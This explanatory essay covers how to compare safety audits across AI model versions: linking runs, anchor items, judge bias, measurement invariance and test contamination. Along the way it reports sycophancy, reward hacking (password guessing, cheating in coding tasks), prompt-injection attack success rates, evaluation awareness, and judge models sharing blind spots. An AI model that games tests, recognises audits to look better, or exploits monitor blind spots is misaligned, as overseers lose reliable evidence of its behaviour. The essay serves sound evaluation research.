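Without linking runs, the developer has only the published scores, 20 for the old version on the old test and 24 for the new version on the new test, so sycophancy appears to have risen by 4 points. Running the old version on the new test gives 26, which means sycophancy fell by 2 points when both versions took the same test. The apparent 4-point rise is the sum of a 6-point rise due to the change of test and a 2-point fall between the versions.

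Running the old version on the new test is the more useful of the two linking runs, because the developer will keep using the new test. In the other run, the new version scores 19 on the old test, a fall of 1 point. The size of the change differs by 1 point between the two tests.

A disagreement this small is probably noise. If each score has a standard error of 1.5 points, as in the earlier examples, the disagreement has a standard error of 1.5 × √4, or 3 points, because it depends on all four scores. It would have to exceed about 5.9 points to be distinguishable from noise. The separate falls of 1 and 2 points aren't reliable either, since each like-for-like change has a standard error of 2.12. Because the tests roughly agree, the developer can average the two changes, which gives a fall of 1.5 points with a standard error of 1.5, still too small to distinguish from no change.

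Suppose instead that the new version had scored 30 on the old test. It would then be 10 points worse than its predecessor on the old test and 2 points better on the new one, so the two comparisons would differ by 12 points. Averaging them would be meaningless. The new version may have improved in the kind of scenario the designers added while getting worse in the kind they removed. The new judge may also miss faults that the old judge caught. The developer can investigate by changing one part of the test at a time, for example by having both judges score the same transcripts.

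#### A real disagreement

Anthropic published all four scores when Gray Swan introduced a stronger version of its Shade attacker for the 40 coding scenarios. These are the success rates with thinking on and without the company's extra protection against prompt injection:

| | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attacker | 2.68% | 9.26% | Fable 5.1 worse by 6.6 points |
| Stronger attacker | 90.93% | 56.87% | Fable 5.1 better by 34.1 points |

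The stronger attacker succeeded less often against Fable 5.1 than against Opus 5. Someone who had only the original result for Opus 5 and the new result for Fable 5.1 would wrongly conclude that attacks had become 21 times as successful.

The models rank differently under the two attackers partly because Fable 5.1's safeguards passed most requests to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses in the original test and handled about 64% of requests in the new one. In the new test, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 went through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly succeeded. The stronger attacker did succeed against Opus 5 itself.

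Anthropic will use the stronger attacker as its main coding test from now on. Because it ran both attackers on the same models, later readers can see that the jump in success rates came from the test. A single factor wouldn't convert old scores to new ones, though, because the stronger attacker multiplied Opus 5's rate by 34 and Fable 5.1's by only 6.

### Anchor items

Exam boards face the same problem every year. They can't reuse last year's paper, because pupils may have seen it, and they can't ask last year's pupils to sit the new one. If this year's average is higher, the pupils may be better or the paper may be easier.

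Examiners often solve this by including some of the same questions, called anchor items, in both papers. If this year's pupils do no better than last year's on the anchor items but score 5 points higher overall, the new paper was probably easier. The examiners can then adjust the scores, a process called equating.

In an audit, the anchors are scenarios that stay the same from one release to the next. In an invented example, an old version gives way in 20% of scenarios on the old test and 22% of the anchors. Its successor gives way in 24% of scenarios on the new test and 21% of the anchors. The successor gives way 1 percentage point less often on the anchors, so we'd estimate that the old version would have given way in about 25% of scenarios on the new test. This assumes that the two versions differ by the same number of points on the rest of the test as on the anchors.

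The anchors therefore have to resemble the whole test in content and difficulty. If they all concern historical dates, they won't reveal a change in how the model handles drug doses. There also have to be many of them. In the earlier example, 400 shared scenarios gave a paired standard error of 2.09 points. With 100 anchors it would be about 4.2, so a difference of 1 point would mean very little. Examiners also check for anchors whose scores change much more than the others, and may drop them. A model may suddenly do better on one scenario because that scenario was in its training data.

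An audit scenario is the same item in two tests only if the investigator and judge are also the same, unlike a maths exam question, which has the same correct answer every year. If the developer has replaced the judge, it also needs to have the new judge score the old version's answers to the anchor scenarios shared by both tests.

A developer that still has the old version doesn't need anchors, because it can run that version on the whole new test and get a more precise answer. Anchors are most valuable to outsiders, who may lose access to the old version. If many of the 1,300 scenarios in the Opus 4.8 audit are still among the 2,100 in the later one, they could already serve as anchors. But Anthropic publishes averages over all the scenarios, so outsiders can't separate the scores for the old ones. Anthropic could publish a second average for the scenarios that carried over without running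 any extra sessions.

### Re-scoring old transcripts

If the old model is no longer available but its transcripts are, the new judge can score them. This removes the effect of a change in the judge or the scoring instructions. The judge can also score the transcripts on measures that didn't exist when the old model was tested, such as how often it accepted unverifiable authorization.

Anthropic appears to have done this in its study of cheating during training. It used Opus 4.8 to identify successful cheating by every model it compared. The earliest of these, Opus 4.6, finished training before Opus 4.8 existed, so Anthropic must have scored at least some of the older episodes after they were run. In a large family of coding environments, the earlier models successfully cheated in 0.12% to 0.44% of episodes and Mythos 5.1 in about 0.06%. A change of judge can't explain the difference, because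 Opus 4.8 scored every model.

Re-scoring also shows how much of a drift came from the judge. Suppose the old judge scored the old version at 20 and the new judge, reading the same transcripts, scores it at 23 (invented figures). The change of judge then accounts for 3 points. If the old version scores 26 on the complete new test, as in the table above, the other 3 points of the 6-point rise come from changes in the scenarios, the investigator or the tools.

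Re-scoring old transcripts with the new judge can't change what happened in the conversation. If the old investigator never claimed to have a manager's permission, the transcript can't show whether the old version would have believed the claim. The new judge will give a low score for accepting unverifiable authorization, which looks like good behaviour even though the old version had no chance to accept any. The tester should therefore score only the transcripts in which somebody made such a claim, and even these may have come from a weaker investigator that stopped too soon. Re-scoring also can't correct for a faulty sandbox or a wrong effort setting.

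Some evidence may also be missing from the files. The audit includes a measure of unfaithful thinking, which requires the model's reasoning as well as its answers. An outsider who saved only the answers can't apply that measure later.

The tester can also have the old judge score the new version's transcripts. This is possible only if the old judge is still available, so a tester should save the judge's exact version and instructions as part of the baseline. However, an older judge may miss subtle faults in a more capable model and make it look better than it is. If the two judges disagree about whether the trait has risen or fallen, people need to read some of the transcripts.

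### Judges from the same family

*Automated Behavioral Audit* reports that before Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a variant of the previous frontier model with weaker safeguards as its investigator and judge. This avoided having a new model grade itself, but when the previous model is also the baseline, the baseline is graded by a variant of itself.

Suppose a judge is 0.1 points too lenient towards its own transcripts, and the true scores are 2.0 for the old version and 1.8 for the new one, where lower is better. If the old version is the judge, it scores itself 1.9, which halves the apparent improvement from 0.2 to 0.1. If the developer always uses the latest predecessor as the judge, each new version will look 0.1 points worse against its predecessor than it should.

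This kind of favouritism probably doesn't explain the main results for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 was the judge and still scored worse than Mythos 5.1, so correcting for any bias towards itself would widen that gap. If the judge also favoured models similar to itself, that would presumably help Mythos 5.1, which is in the same product line, more than Opus 5. Opus 5 still came out slightly ahead, and correcting for this bias would increase its lead.

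Shared blind spots are harder to deal with. Models from one family are trained similarly, so a judge may accept behaviour that it would show itself. Both versions would then score well despite having the same fault, and the comparison would show no change. Using two judges from the family gives little protection, because their agreement may only reflect their similar training. In the audit of Opus 4.8, Anthropic used Mythos Preview and a variant of Opus 4.7 as judges, and these were also the main models it compared Opus 4.8 with. Anthropic also used Opus 4.7 to review Opus 4.8's training transcripts, so both checks could have missed a fault that Opus 4.7 tends to miss.

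Anthropic's computer-use training somewhat supports this concern, since people reviewing episodes by hand noticed that the model was being rewarded for guessing passwords. Anthropic says that model-based classifiers often can't tell whether an action in such a complex setting should count as cheating. This may be because the task is difficult rather than because the classifiers are similar to the model they judge, but a second Claude judge would be unlikely to solve either problem.

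#### Evidence of favouritism

Models used as judges sometimes favour their own answers. Qwen 2.5 7B appeared to do this when Zhu and colleagues had it score its own answers and Claude Sonnet 4.6's. But Qwen is a much weaker model than Claude, and may just have been a poor judge of quality.

Anthropic checks for leniency towards Claude using transcripts that contain unacceptable behaviour, such as misleading output or unauthorized actions. It found a small bias in Mythos 5.1, much of which should cancel out when every model in an audit is a Claude model. The bias would matter more if Anthropic used Mythos 5.1 to compare Claude with other developers' models.

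Anthropic has checked whether the choice of investigator affects its results. For Mythos Preview, the trends were consistent whether Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview ran the sessions, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic found no case where changing the investigator would have turned a significant result in favour of one model into a significant result against it.

This second check is fairly weak. Suppose one investigator finds a significant improvement of 0.3 points in the new version, and the other finds a non-significant decline of 0.1 points (invented figures). These results would pass the check despite pointing in opposite directions. A stricter check would calculate the improvement separately for each investigator and test whether the two figures differ, as with the two tests in a linking run.

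A judge model from another developer would be a better check on shared blind spots, though it may have some of the same ones. The judge has to stay the same from one release to the next, but it doesn't have to be the best available model. Outsiders could run this check with Petri, without Anthropic's help.

Human scores can provide a more independent standard. The developer could have people score a few hundred transcripts, keep these out of training, and give the same set to every new judge. If the human average for sycophancy is 3.0 and successive judges give 3.1, 2.8 and 2.4 (invented figures), the judges are becoming more lenient, and an apparent fall in sycophancy over the same releases may only reflect that leniency. Anthropic's experts already read hundreds of transcripts for the Mythos 5.1 assessment. The developer would need to add newly scored transcripts occasionally, because the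 original set can't include kinds of misbehaviour that no model had yet shown.

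## Does the same test measure the same trait in both versions?

Two versions can take the same test, with the same judge and settings, and still get scores that mean different things. Similarly, a maths test full of long word problems measures maths in a fluent reader, but it partly measures reading in a child who struggles with the text. If that child's reading improves over the summer, her maths score will rise even if she has learned no maths.

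Measurement invariance means that a given score reflects the same level of the same trait in both versions. Using the same test doesn't guarantee this, because newer versions usually know more and reason better, and both differences can affect a trait score.

In a hypothetical sycophancy test, a tester asks a model 1,000 factual questions. Whenever the model answers correctly, the tester insists that the answer is wrong. The score is the share of correct answers the model abandons.

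| | Version A abandons | Version B abandons |
|---|---|---|
| 600 questions that both answer correctly | 120 (20%) | 60 (10%) |
| 300 questions that only B answers correctly | – | 150 (50%) |
| All correct answers | 120 of 600 (20%) | 210 of 900 (23%) |

On the questions that both versions can answer, B gives way half as often as A. B's overall sycophancy score is higher because the tester also challenged it on 300 harder questions, where its knowledge is new and perhaps less secure. The tester didn't challenge A on those questions because A had no correct answer to abandon. After the objections, B still gives 690 correct answers, compared with 480 for A.

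### Two ways to repair the comparison

The simplest fix is to compare the versions only on the 600 shared questions. This is easy to explain, but it leaves out B's behavior on a third of the questions it can answer.

The other repair is to adjust for difficulty, and the relevant difficulty is how hard each question is for the version that answers it. The tester can ask every question 20 times without any pressure. If a version gives the same answer every time, it is certain; if its answers are split, it is near its boundary, the point where it could go either way. The analyst then compares the versions at equal levels of certainty, for example with a regression:

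log-odds of giving way = a + b × certainty + c × version

Here c is the difference between the versions that certainty doesn't explain.

The two repairs can give different results. Suppose each version abandons 10% of the answers it is certain of and 70% of those near its boundary. A is certain of 500 answers and near its boundary on 100, so it abandons 50 + 70 = 120. B is certain of 700, including all 600 shared questions, and near its boundary on 200, so it abandons 70 + 140 = 210. These totals match the table, but c is now zero. B abandons fewer answers than A on the shared questions only because it is more certain of them.

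Users who ask those 600 questions are better off with B, whatever the reason, so results on the shared questions are more useful for a release decision. But a developer that wants to know whether its training has made the model less inclined to yield should compare the versions where they are equally certain of their answers.

### The size of the problem in current models

Certainty makes a large difference in practice. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with about 760,000 replayed conversations. Each replay contains a question, an answer already given, and one line of user pushback. A matching replay leaves out the pushback, so comparing the two shows how often the pushback itself changes the answer.

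Models judged whether the action in each of 240 short moral stories was wrong or acceptable. A mildly worded opposing opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on stories near a model's boundary between the two verdicts than on stories where the model had always given the same verdict. For Sonnet 5, the effect was 92 points on the ten stories nearest its boundary, 25.5 points overall, and still 17.5 points on stories where all 21 of its earlier answers had agreed.

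The wording of the pushback mattered even more for comparing versions. Two of the eleven models are Sonnet 4.6 and the later Sonnet 5, and the table gives the increase in changed verdicts for each:

| | User states the opposite opinion | User doubts the answer without stating an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 points | 15.2 points |
| Sonnet 5 | 25.5 points | 4.0 points |

A developer would conclude that sycophancy had risen steeply from one version to the next if it tested only with opposing opinions, but that it had fallen by almost three-quarters if it tested only with bare doubts.

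Three strengths of opinion ranked ten of the models similarly, with an average correlation of 0.82, as did three polite forms of doubt, with an average of 0.88. But the average correlation between an opinion and a doubt was −0.01. When models had to answer yes or no, that correlation rose to 0.65, partly because pressure pushed them towards the word "no". It was 0.34 when counting only the questions where changing the verdict meant answering "yes".

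Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, where a changed answer can be a correction. Under pressure, Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation. It showed written working in 15% of its replies without pushback and in 70% to 91% under most of the polite pushback lines, and at least 84% of the reworked replies ended on the correct side. Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without any visible working, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones. A test that measures only how often answers change would count both models' behaviour as sycophancy, so a new version that is better at checking its work could score worse.

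### The GPT-4 dispute of 2023

A change in a model's habits can distort its capability score, just as capability can distort a trait score. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the paper's first version, published that July, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and journalists asked whether ChatGPT was getting stupider.

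All the numbers in that test were prime. AI Snake Oil's *is gpt 4 getting worse over time*, a commentary by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, added composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the June model called almost every number composite. A model that calls every number composite would fail a test containing only primes and get full marks on one containing only composites. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but that the paper had no evidence of lost capability.

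In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues used equal numbers of primes and composites, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. A model that gave the same answer every time would score about 50%, so the critics were right about the June model's habit. If the March model's results on primes were the same as in the original paper, it must have been right about roughly 70% of the composites, which means it could tell the two kinds apart fairly well.

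The length of the answers suggests why. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 821 characters to about 4, according to Svět hardware's *GPT-4 se v průběhu času stává hloupějším a hloupějším, GPT-3.5 naopak*, a Czech report on the first version of the paper. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The March model usually wrote it out, but the June model tended to reply with one word. Users who relied on that prompt got worse answers, but a different prompt might have restored the reasoning.

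The code test had a similar flaw. It counted code as working only if the whole reply would run, and the June model had begun to add formatting marks around its code. GPT-4's score fell from 52% to 10%, but this drop is weak evidence of a change in its programming ability. Zou later said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse.

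Sycophancy tests can be fixed in the same way as adding composites, by including users who are right. Suppose a model gives way to 20% of users who are wrong and 60% of those who are right, and its successor gives way to 10% and 30% (invented figures). If the test included only mistaken users, sycophancy would appear to have halved. Including both kinds of user shows that the new version is more stubborn with everyone, and half as likely to accept a valid correction.

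A version's training cutoff can also bias its answers in one direction. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests how well models spot invented academic references. Every model wrongly flagged far more genuine references to recent papers than to older ones. The models also caught more of the invented references to recent papers, but only because they flagged nearly everything. A successor with more recent training data could do better on the same list without being any better at checking references.

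### Different behaviours called sycophancy

A trait name can cover several behaviours that don't change together. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers on sycophancy. They sorted the behaviours by whether the model favours the user's position or flatters the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through tone, framing and omission. Most of the papers study open agreement, and 44 cover cases where the model contradicts a correct answer to match a user's mistake. Only one covers subtle deference to the user's abilities, such as quietly lowering the standard for feedback.

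Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts on sycophancy and related subjects. Although 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, they disagreed about which behaviours count. They broadly accepted that agreeing with a user's position is sycophantic, even when the agreement is subtle. They reliably recognised sycophancy towards the user as a person only when it was open, as with flattery.

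This makes claims of improvement hard to interpret. OpenAI reported that it had designed GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, but it was still substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, a benchmark of open-ended personal advice. These can both be true, because training a model to stand by its factual answers doesn't necessarily stop it from taking the user's side in a family argument. Gemini was also the least sycophantic model tested on ELEPHANT but the most sycophantic on SycEval, which challenges factual answers. The two benchmarks may have used different versions of Gemini, so this contrast is only suggestive.

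Syco-bench has four tests, which measure whether a model sides with the user against a friend, copies the user's opinion, prefers ideas credited to the user, and plays along with delusions. Its developers found that the four scores were generally weakly related. They suggest that each test may capture a separate part of sycophancy, or that some of the tests may not measure it well. In either case, averaging the scores would make it hard to tell what had changed between versions.

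#### Queen and Zou's retests

The longest comparison across model generations had a similar result. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited claims about language models on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. Zou also co-wrote the GPT-4 study. For each claim, Queen and Zou ran the same test on all the models and fitted a trend line by release date. They then divided the fitted effect for September 2026 by the effect in the original paper. A ratio of 1 means the effect is as strong as it was originally, and 0 means it has disappeared. They count a claim as expired if its ratio is 0.2 or below.

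| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% |
| Persists | 8 | 16% |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% |

Six of the eleven claims about sycophancy and deception no longer held, including the finding that models abandon correct answers when challenged. But models' tendency to adjust praise to a user's stated preference grew stronger. A developer that tracked only how often models abandoned correct answers would have reported steady progress. Models acting as judges also showed a stronger preference for their own writing, which is a bad sign for audits in which a model grades others in its own family.

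These verdicts describe a trend across the industry, so they can't show how a particular model differs from its predecessor. As Queen and Zou point out, a claim can expire even if the effect remains strong in some models. Haiku 4.5, for example, is a recent model that still gives in to pushback. In Huang and Zhang's arithmetic test, it changed its answers about 70 percentage points more often when it was given an opposing opinion than when it got no pushback.

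Greater capability may also explain part of the fading. If newer models are more confident of the right answers to the original questions than older ones were, they will abandon fewer of them, even if they yield just as readily when their confidence is low. Regression to the mean could contribute too, because findings with unusually large effects are more likely to be widely cited.

The study appeared as a web page on 2 November 2026 and has not been peer-reviewed. In a blog post published the next day, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) argues that months of review would probably have made the results outdated.

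### Risk appetite and arithmetic

Researchers often measure people's appetite for risk by offering a choice between a sure amount and a gamble, such as £45 for certain or a coin toss that pays £100 for heads and nothing for tails. The coin toss is worth £50 on average. A person who takes the £45 is probably averse to risk, but a model that takes it may instead have miscalculated the coin toss's average value.

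In an invented example, two versions of a model face the same 100 choices between a gamble and a safer option, and both try to pick the one with the higher average value. The old version calculates correctly in 70 of the choices and picks at random in the other 30, so it gets 85 right on average. The new version always calculates correctly. If the gamble is worth more in 80 of the choices, the old version takes 0.85 × 80 + 0.15 × 20 = 71 gambles and the new one takes 80. Risk appetite seems to have risen by 9 percentage points, although only the arithmetic has improved.

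If the gamble had the higher average value in 50 choices and the sure amount had it in the other 50, both versions would take 50 gambles. The tester could also ask each version for the average values separately, and compare the versions only on choices where both had calculated those values correctly.

Refusals cause a different problem, because the result can depend on how the tester counts them. In an invented example, the old version declines to answer 40 of 100 questions about gambling and gambles in 30 of the other 60. The new version declines only 5 and gambles in 38 of the other 95. The gambling rate falls from 50% to 40% if the tester leaves out refusals, but rises from 30% to 38% if the tester counts them as safe choices. A tester can check whether refusals affect the conclusion by counting them all as safe choices and then all as gambles. In this example, that gives a range of 30%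 to 70% for the old version and 38% to 43% for the new one, so the test can't show whether risk appetite rose or fell. Huang and Zhang ran a similar check on invalid replies, and the direction of their main results for fixed answer formats stayed the same.

Consistent answers on a test can come from a learned stock response rather than a stable preference. For example, a model trained to always recommend the option with the higher average value will answer questions about gambles consistently, but those answers may not predict whether it deletes a folder without asking.

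Scoring actions avoids some of these difficulties, but capability still matters. An old version might delete a folder because it looks like a duplicate, while a new one deletes it after comparing every file. Both deleted the folder without permission, but the new version took much less risk. The judge needs to see what each version checked, and the scoring instructions have to specify whether checking affects the score.

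### Three kinds of deference

Deference includes obeying the business that deploys a model, giving in to the person who uses it, and believing a stranger who claims authority. A scenario in which a business's instructions conflict with a user's demands can't measure the first two separately, because the model can only defer to one by resisting the other.

The two tendencies also seem to change in different directions in real releases. In Anthropic's audit, Mythos 5.1 yielded less to users than Opus 5 did but believed claims of authority more readily. A single deference score could have gone up or down depending on how many scenarios of each kind the audit contained.

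Kumar and Chopra (2026), whom Huang and Zhang cite, draw a similar distinction in the title of their paper on authority bias: "source deference and user agreement are not interchangeable". If a user says "a professor told me it was 1606" and the model accepts the date, it may be deferring to the professor, agreeing with the user, or both. To separate the two, a tester needs one version of the scenario with the professor and one without.

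Better tools can also change what a deference score means. Suppose a stranger who says he works in IT security asks for a file. The old version can't search the staff directory and sends the file on his word alone. The new version sends it after finding his name in the directory. A judge that counts only the files sent would record the same deference in both versions.

### Testing for invariance with two test-takers

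Psychologists have standard ways to check whether a test works the same in two groups. One of them looks for differential item functioning, which means that people with the same level of a trait respond differently to an item depending on their group. A simple model for the chance p that a version gives way in a scenario is

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b

where θ is the version's level of sycophancy and b is how strongly the scenario discourages giving way. Measurement invariance requires each scenario's b to be the same for both versions.

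With only two versions, nobody can fully test this. If every b falls by 1 in the new version, the predicted scores are exactly the same as if θ had risen by 1. The data can show only that some scenarios have shifted more than others.

Suppose an audit covers four topics and finds that the new version gives way more often than the old one, by 1, 2 and 3 points on three topics and by 14 on drug doses, each with a standard error of 4 points (invented figures). The rise for drug doses is 12 points above the average of the other three, with a standard error of 4 × √(1 + 1/3), or 4.6 points, so z is 2.6. That just passes the Bonferroni cut-off of 2.5 for four topics. The new version may have become more sycophantic about drugs, or it may have learned facts about drugs that it isn't yet sure of. Checking its certainty on those questions and reading the transcripts would help to decide between these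 explanations.

Factor analysis looks for sets of items whose scores rise and fall together across many test-takers. To compare two groups of people, psychologists check whether the same items belong together in both groups, then whether the items are linked equally strongly to the trait, and finally whether people with the same level of the trait get the same average score on each item. Comparing the groups' averages requires all three to hold, and the checks normally need hundreds of people. They are impossible with only two model versions, because a straight line can always join two points, so the correlation between any two measures is exactly +1 or −1.

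Running more conversations makes each version's scores more precise but doesn't add test-takers. Including other models does, but studies rarely include enough of them. With ten independent models, a correlation of zero has a 95% interval from about −0.63 to 0.63. Huang and Zhang report a much narrower interval, from −0.06 to 0.21, for their correlation of −0.01, but they calculated it by resampling the stories. It doesn't show how much the correlation might change with ten different models, and models from the same developer aren't independent anyway.

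Developers could enlarge the sample of models they test by including saved checkpoints from training. Huang and Zhang describe a companion paper by Huang and Cai that measures yielding at 741 checkpoints from 30 series of open models. Neighbouring checkpoints are very similar, so the 741 provide much less evidence than 741 separate models would.

Another option is to run each version under 50 different system prompts, some strict and some friendly, and see whether flattery and giving way rise and fall together. If they do in the old version but not in the new one, a combined score no longer measures the same trait. But this tests how the behaviours respond to instructions, and they could respond differently to a change in training.

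### Does evidence of reliability expire?

Taken strictly, Lin's warning that evidence of reliability doesn't carry over from one version to the next would require a developer to revalidate its audit for every release. The concern is reasonable, because research on models goes out of date quickly. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) looks at how old the tested models were when results appeared. In one study, the newest model was about 21 days old, but in another the model family was about 639 days old. In his blog post *comparing performance of llms is not very interesting* (2026), Ehud Reiter warns that GPT-4o's lead over a rival in identifying medical conditions doesn't tell us how their successors compare, and that we can't assume a newer model has overcome its predecessor's weaknesses.

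*HALLMARK* tested two Anthropic models in May 2026 and again in September, using the same model names, prompts and settings. One model led by 0.3 percentage points in May, and the other led by the same margin in September. The researchers declined to rank the two. A lead that small could reverse by chance, so the reversal alone doesn't show that either model had changed.

Queen and Zou's results are stronger evidence, but they concern the size of effects, and a trait can fade while the test that measures it remains just as reliable. By their measure, 22% of the claims persisted or grew stronger, and those that expired took about 16 months on average, according to UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in Nature. That average is longer than the gap between most releases, so last month's reliability figures are a sensible starting point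 for planning the next audit.

The developer then has to check those figures on the new version, but repeating the whole audit is inefficient. Even with ten audits of each version, the standard deviation would have to double before the difference was statistically significant. Running 100 scenarios five times each on both versions and comparing the variation within scenarios is much more efficient. If the scores are roughly normal, these 500 conversations per version are enough to detect a change of a little over 10% in the typical run-to-run error. The developer would also need to check how certain the new version is of its answers, because the test can differ between versions even when the new version is perfectly consistent from run to run.

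## What if the newer model has seen the test or recognises it?

Suppose a developer runs an identical audit, with the same scenarios and judge model, on two model versions trained a year apart. The newer version's training data covers an extra year of the web, possibly including papers that print the test's questions. The newer version may also be better at distinguishing tests from real conversations. Either difference can improve its score without any change in how it treats users.

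Contamination and evaluation awareness tend to bias the newer version's score in one direction. A larger audit reduces chance errors, but it doesn't remove this bias.

A newer model can learn about its predecessors' tests from its training data. Anthropic says the training data for Mythos 5.1 runs to June 2026. On 28 May, the company published its card for Opus 4.8, which describes the behavioural audit and defines its measures. Mythos 5.1 may therefore have trained on a description of an earlier form of the audit it later took.

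### Three routes of contamination

Published test items can get into the training data. If a paper prints the question about the Great Fire of London and explains that a good model sticks to 1666, a model trained on that paper may keep to its answer on that question but not on others.

Training on close copies of test scenarios has a broader effect. A developer that wants to reduce sycophancy might write thousands of training conversations in which a user insists on a wrong date, without matching any audit scenario word for word. The model may learn to resist open insistence but still go along with a user who quietly builds the wrong date into a request for an essay. In that case, the improvement is real but narrower than the audit score suggests.

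The developer can also fit a model to the audit without training on any test items, by choosing training changes according to their effect on the score. Suppose it trains ten variants and keeps the one with the best score. Part of that score is probably luck, as with an unusually good predecessor, and even after a repeat audit the variant may just happen to suit these scenarios. Developers have good reason to use audits this way, because they learn which changes work, but they need a separate set of scenarios for the final comparison with the old version.

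Anthropic noticed a habit in Sonnet 4.5 that could improve a test score for the wrong reason. When a simulated user claimed that 10% of Americans were deficient in vitamin D, the model said the true figure was 25% to 40%. When the user claimed 70% in another branch of the conversation, it said 5% to 25%. Both answers would get full marks on a test that only checks whether the model resists exaggerated claims. Anthropic doesn't say what caused the habit, but training that rewarded disagreement more than accuracy could produce it.

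### Evidence of contamination

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models for familiarity with four widely used questionnaires on personality and values. In one task, they removed the most informative word from each item, such as "reserved" from "I see myself as someone who is reserved", and asked the model to fill it in. GPT-4o supplied the right word 40% of the time and GPT-5 79%. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% and the later Sonnet 4.5 64%, so newer versions aren't always more familiar with a test.

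Part of GPT-5's lead may come from skill at guessing words from context. The same doubt applies to another task, in which each model was given an item and a target score. GPT-4o missed the target by 0.77 points on average and GPT-5 by 0.10, whereas random answers on a five-point scale would miss by 1.73. A capable model can work out that agreeing with "is reserved" lowers an extraversion score even if it has never seen the questionnaire. GPT-5 can therefore produce almost any profile on request, which is a good reason to distrust its questionnaire scores, but the result doesn't show that it does this unprompted.

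For sycophancy, it is useful to check whether different kinds of test agree. Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 with four sets of model-written prompts and a smaller handwritten set about users with delusions or severe mental illness. It also had an investigator model improvise longer conversations. Sonnet 4.5 was much less sycophantic than its predecessors on all of these tests. Memorised questions can't explain the result in the improvised conversations, which didn't exist before the test. Training on similar conversations could explain it. Sonnet 4.5 could also have recognised the test, since signs of evaluation awareness grew during its training.

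Mythos 5.1 did worse on MASK than recent versions. Exposure to the public prompts would normally improve a model's score, so contamination is unlikely to explain the decline, although it could have hidden part of it.

### Checking with fresh items

A tester can estimate contamination by adding items that nobody has published. In this invented example, the scores are the percentage of items on which each version gives way to a mistaken user:

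| | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public items | 20 | 10 | −10 |
| Equally hard unpublished items | 22 | 19 | −3 |

Without contamination, we'd expect the public score to fall by about 3 points too, so the other 7 of the 10 points may be due to contamination.

This assumes that neither version has seen the unpublished items, and that a real improvement would lower both scores by the same number of points. The public and unpublished sets also have to cover the same topics with the same kinds of pressure. It's hard to show that the two sets are equally difficult, because the old version may have seen the public items too. If contamination caused the old version's 2-point advantage on those items, then it gives the new version a 9-point advantage, and the 7 points are only the difference between the two.

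The 7-point estimate is also rough. If each set has 400 items and each change has a paired standard error of 2.09 points, as in the earlier example, the estimate has a standard error of 2.96 points and a 95% interval from 1.2 to 12.8. With only 100 unpublished items, the interval would run from about −2 to 16 and include zero.

Fresh items work best for detecting memorised questions. A model trained on close copies of the test questions will also do well on new items in the same style, so the check will not detect that training. The tester also needs some items that measure the trait in an unfamiliar form, such as the essay request with the wrong date built in. The old version has to answer these too, because they may be harder than the original questions.

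### Favourable answers on recognised questionnaires

Rewording a question doesn't stop a model from recognising what kind of test it belongs to. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-question personality test, asking between one and twenty questions per session. When GPT-4 saw twenty questions at once, it described itself as more agreeable, conscientious, outgoing and open, and less neurotic, than when it saw one at a time. Its scores shifted by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. Paraphrasing the questions made little difference to the shift.

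There was some evidence that recognition was the cause. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five random questions more than 90% of the time. When GPT-4 saw only one question at a time, telling it that it was taking a personality survey shifted its answers about as much as showing it five questions together.

Newer models tended to shift more. Going from one question per prompt to ten moved Llama 2's scores by 0.18 human standard deviations and Llama 3's by 0.98. The measured difference between the two versions could therefore change by about 0.8 standard deviations depending only on the number of questions per prompt.

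More recent work extends this to health questionnaires. O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, had four models answer as a random member of the public. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the answers were significantly healthier or more respectable when the model saw the whole questionnaire at once. The table gives the average scores for two of the models, where a higher score means more symptoms:

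| | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, one question at a time | 13.01 | 13.25 |
| Anxiety, whole questionnaire | 7.57 | 10.06 |
| Depression, one question at a time | 13.50 | 13.52 |
| Depression, whole questionnaire | 7.34 | 11.16 |

The models are almost identical when given the questions separately. When given the whole questionnaire, o1, the later of the two, seems clearly more anxious and depressed. O'Malley didn't design the study to compare versions, but it shows how a difference in response to the questionnaire can be mistaken for a difference in the trait.

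Recognition may not be the whole explanation. O'Malley points out that a longer prompt could also push a model towards a clinical style, or towards the middle of the scale because the questions differ in tone. GPT-4o mini's answers indicated more drinking when the prompt included the whole alcohol questionnaire, which doesn't fit a simple bias towards answers that look good. The study appeared in November 2026, but the answers date from April 2025 and come from one developer's models.

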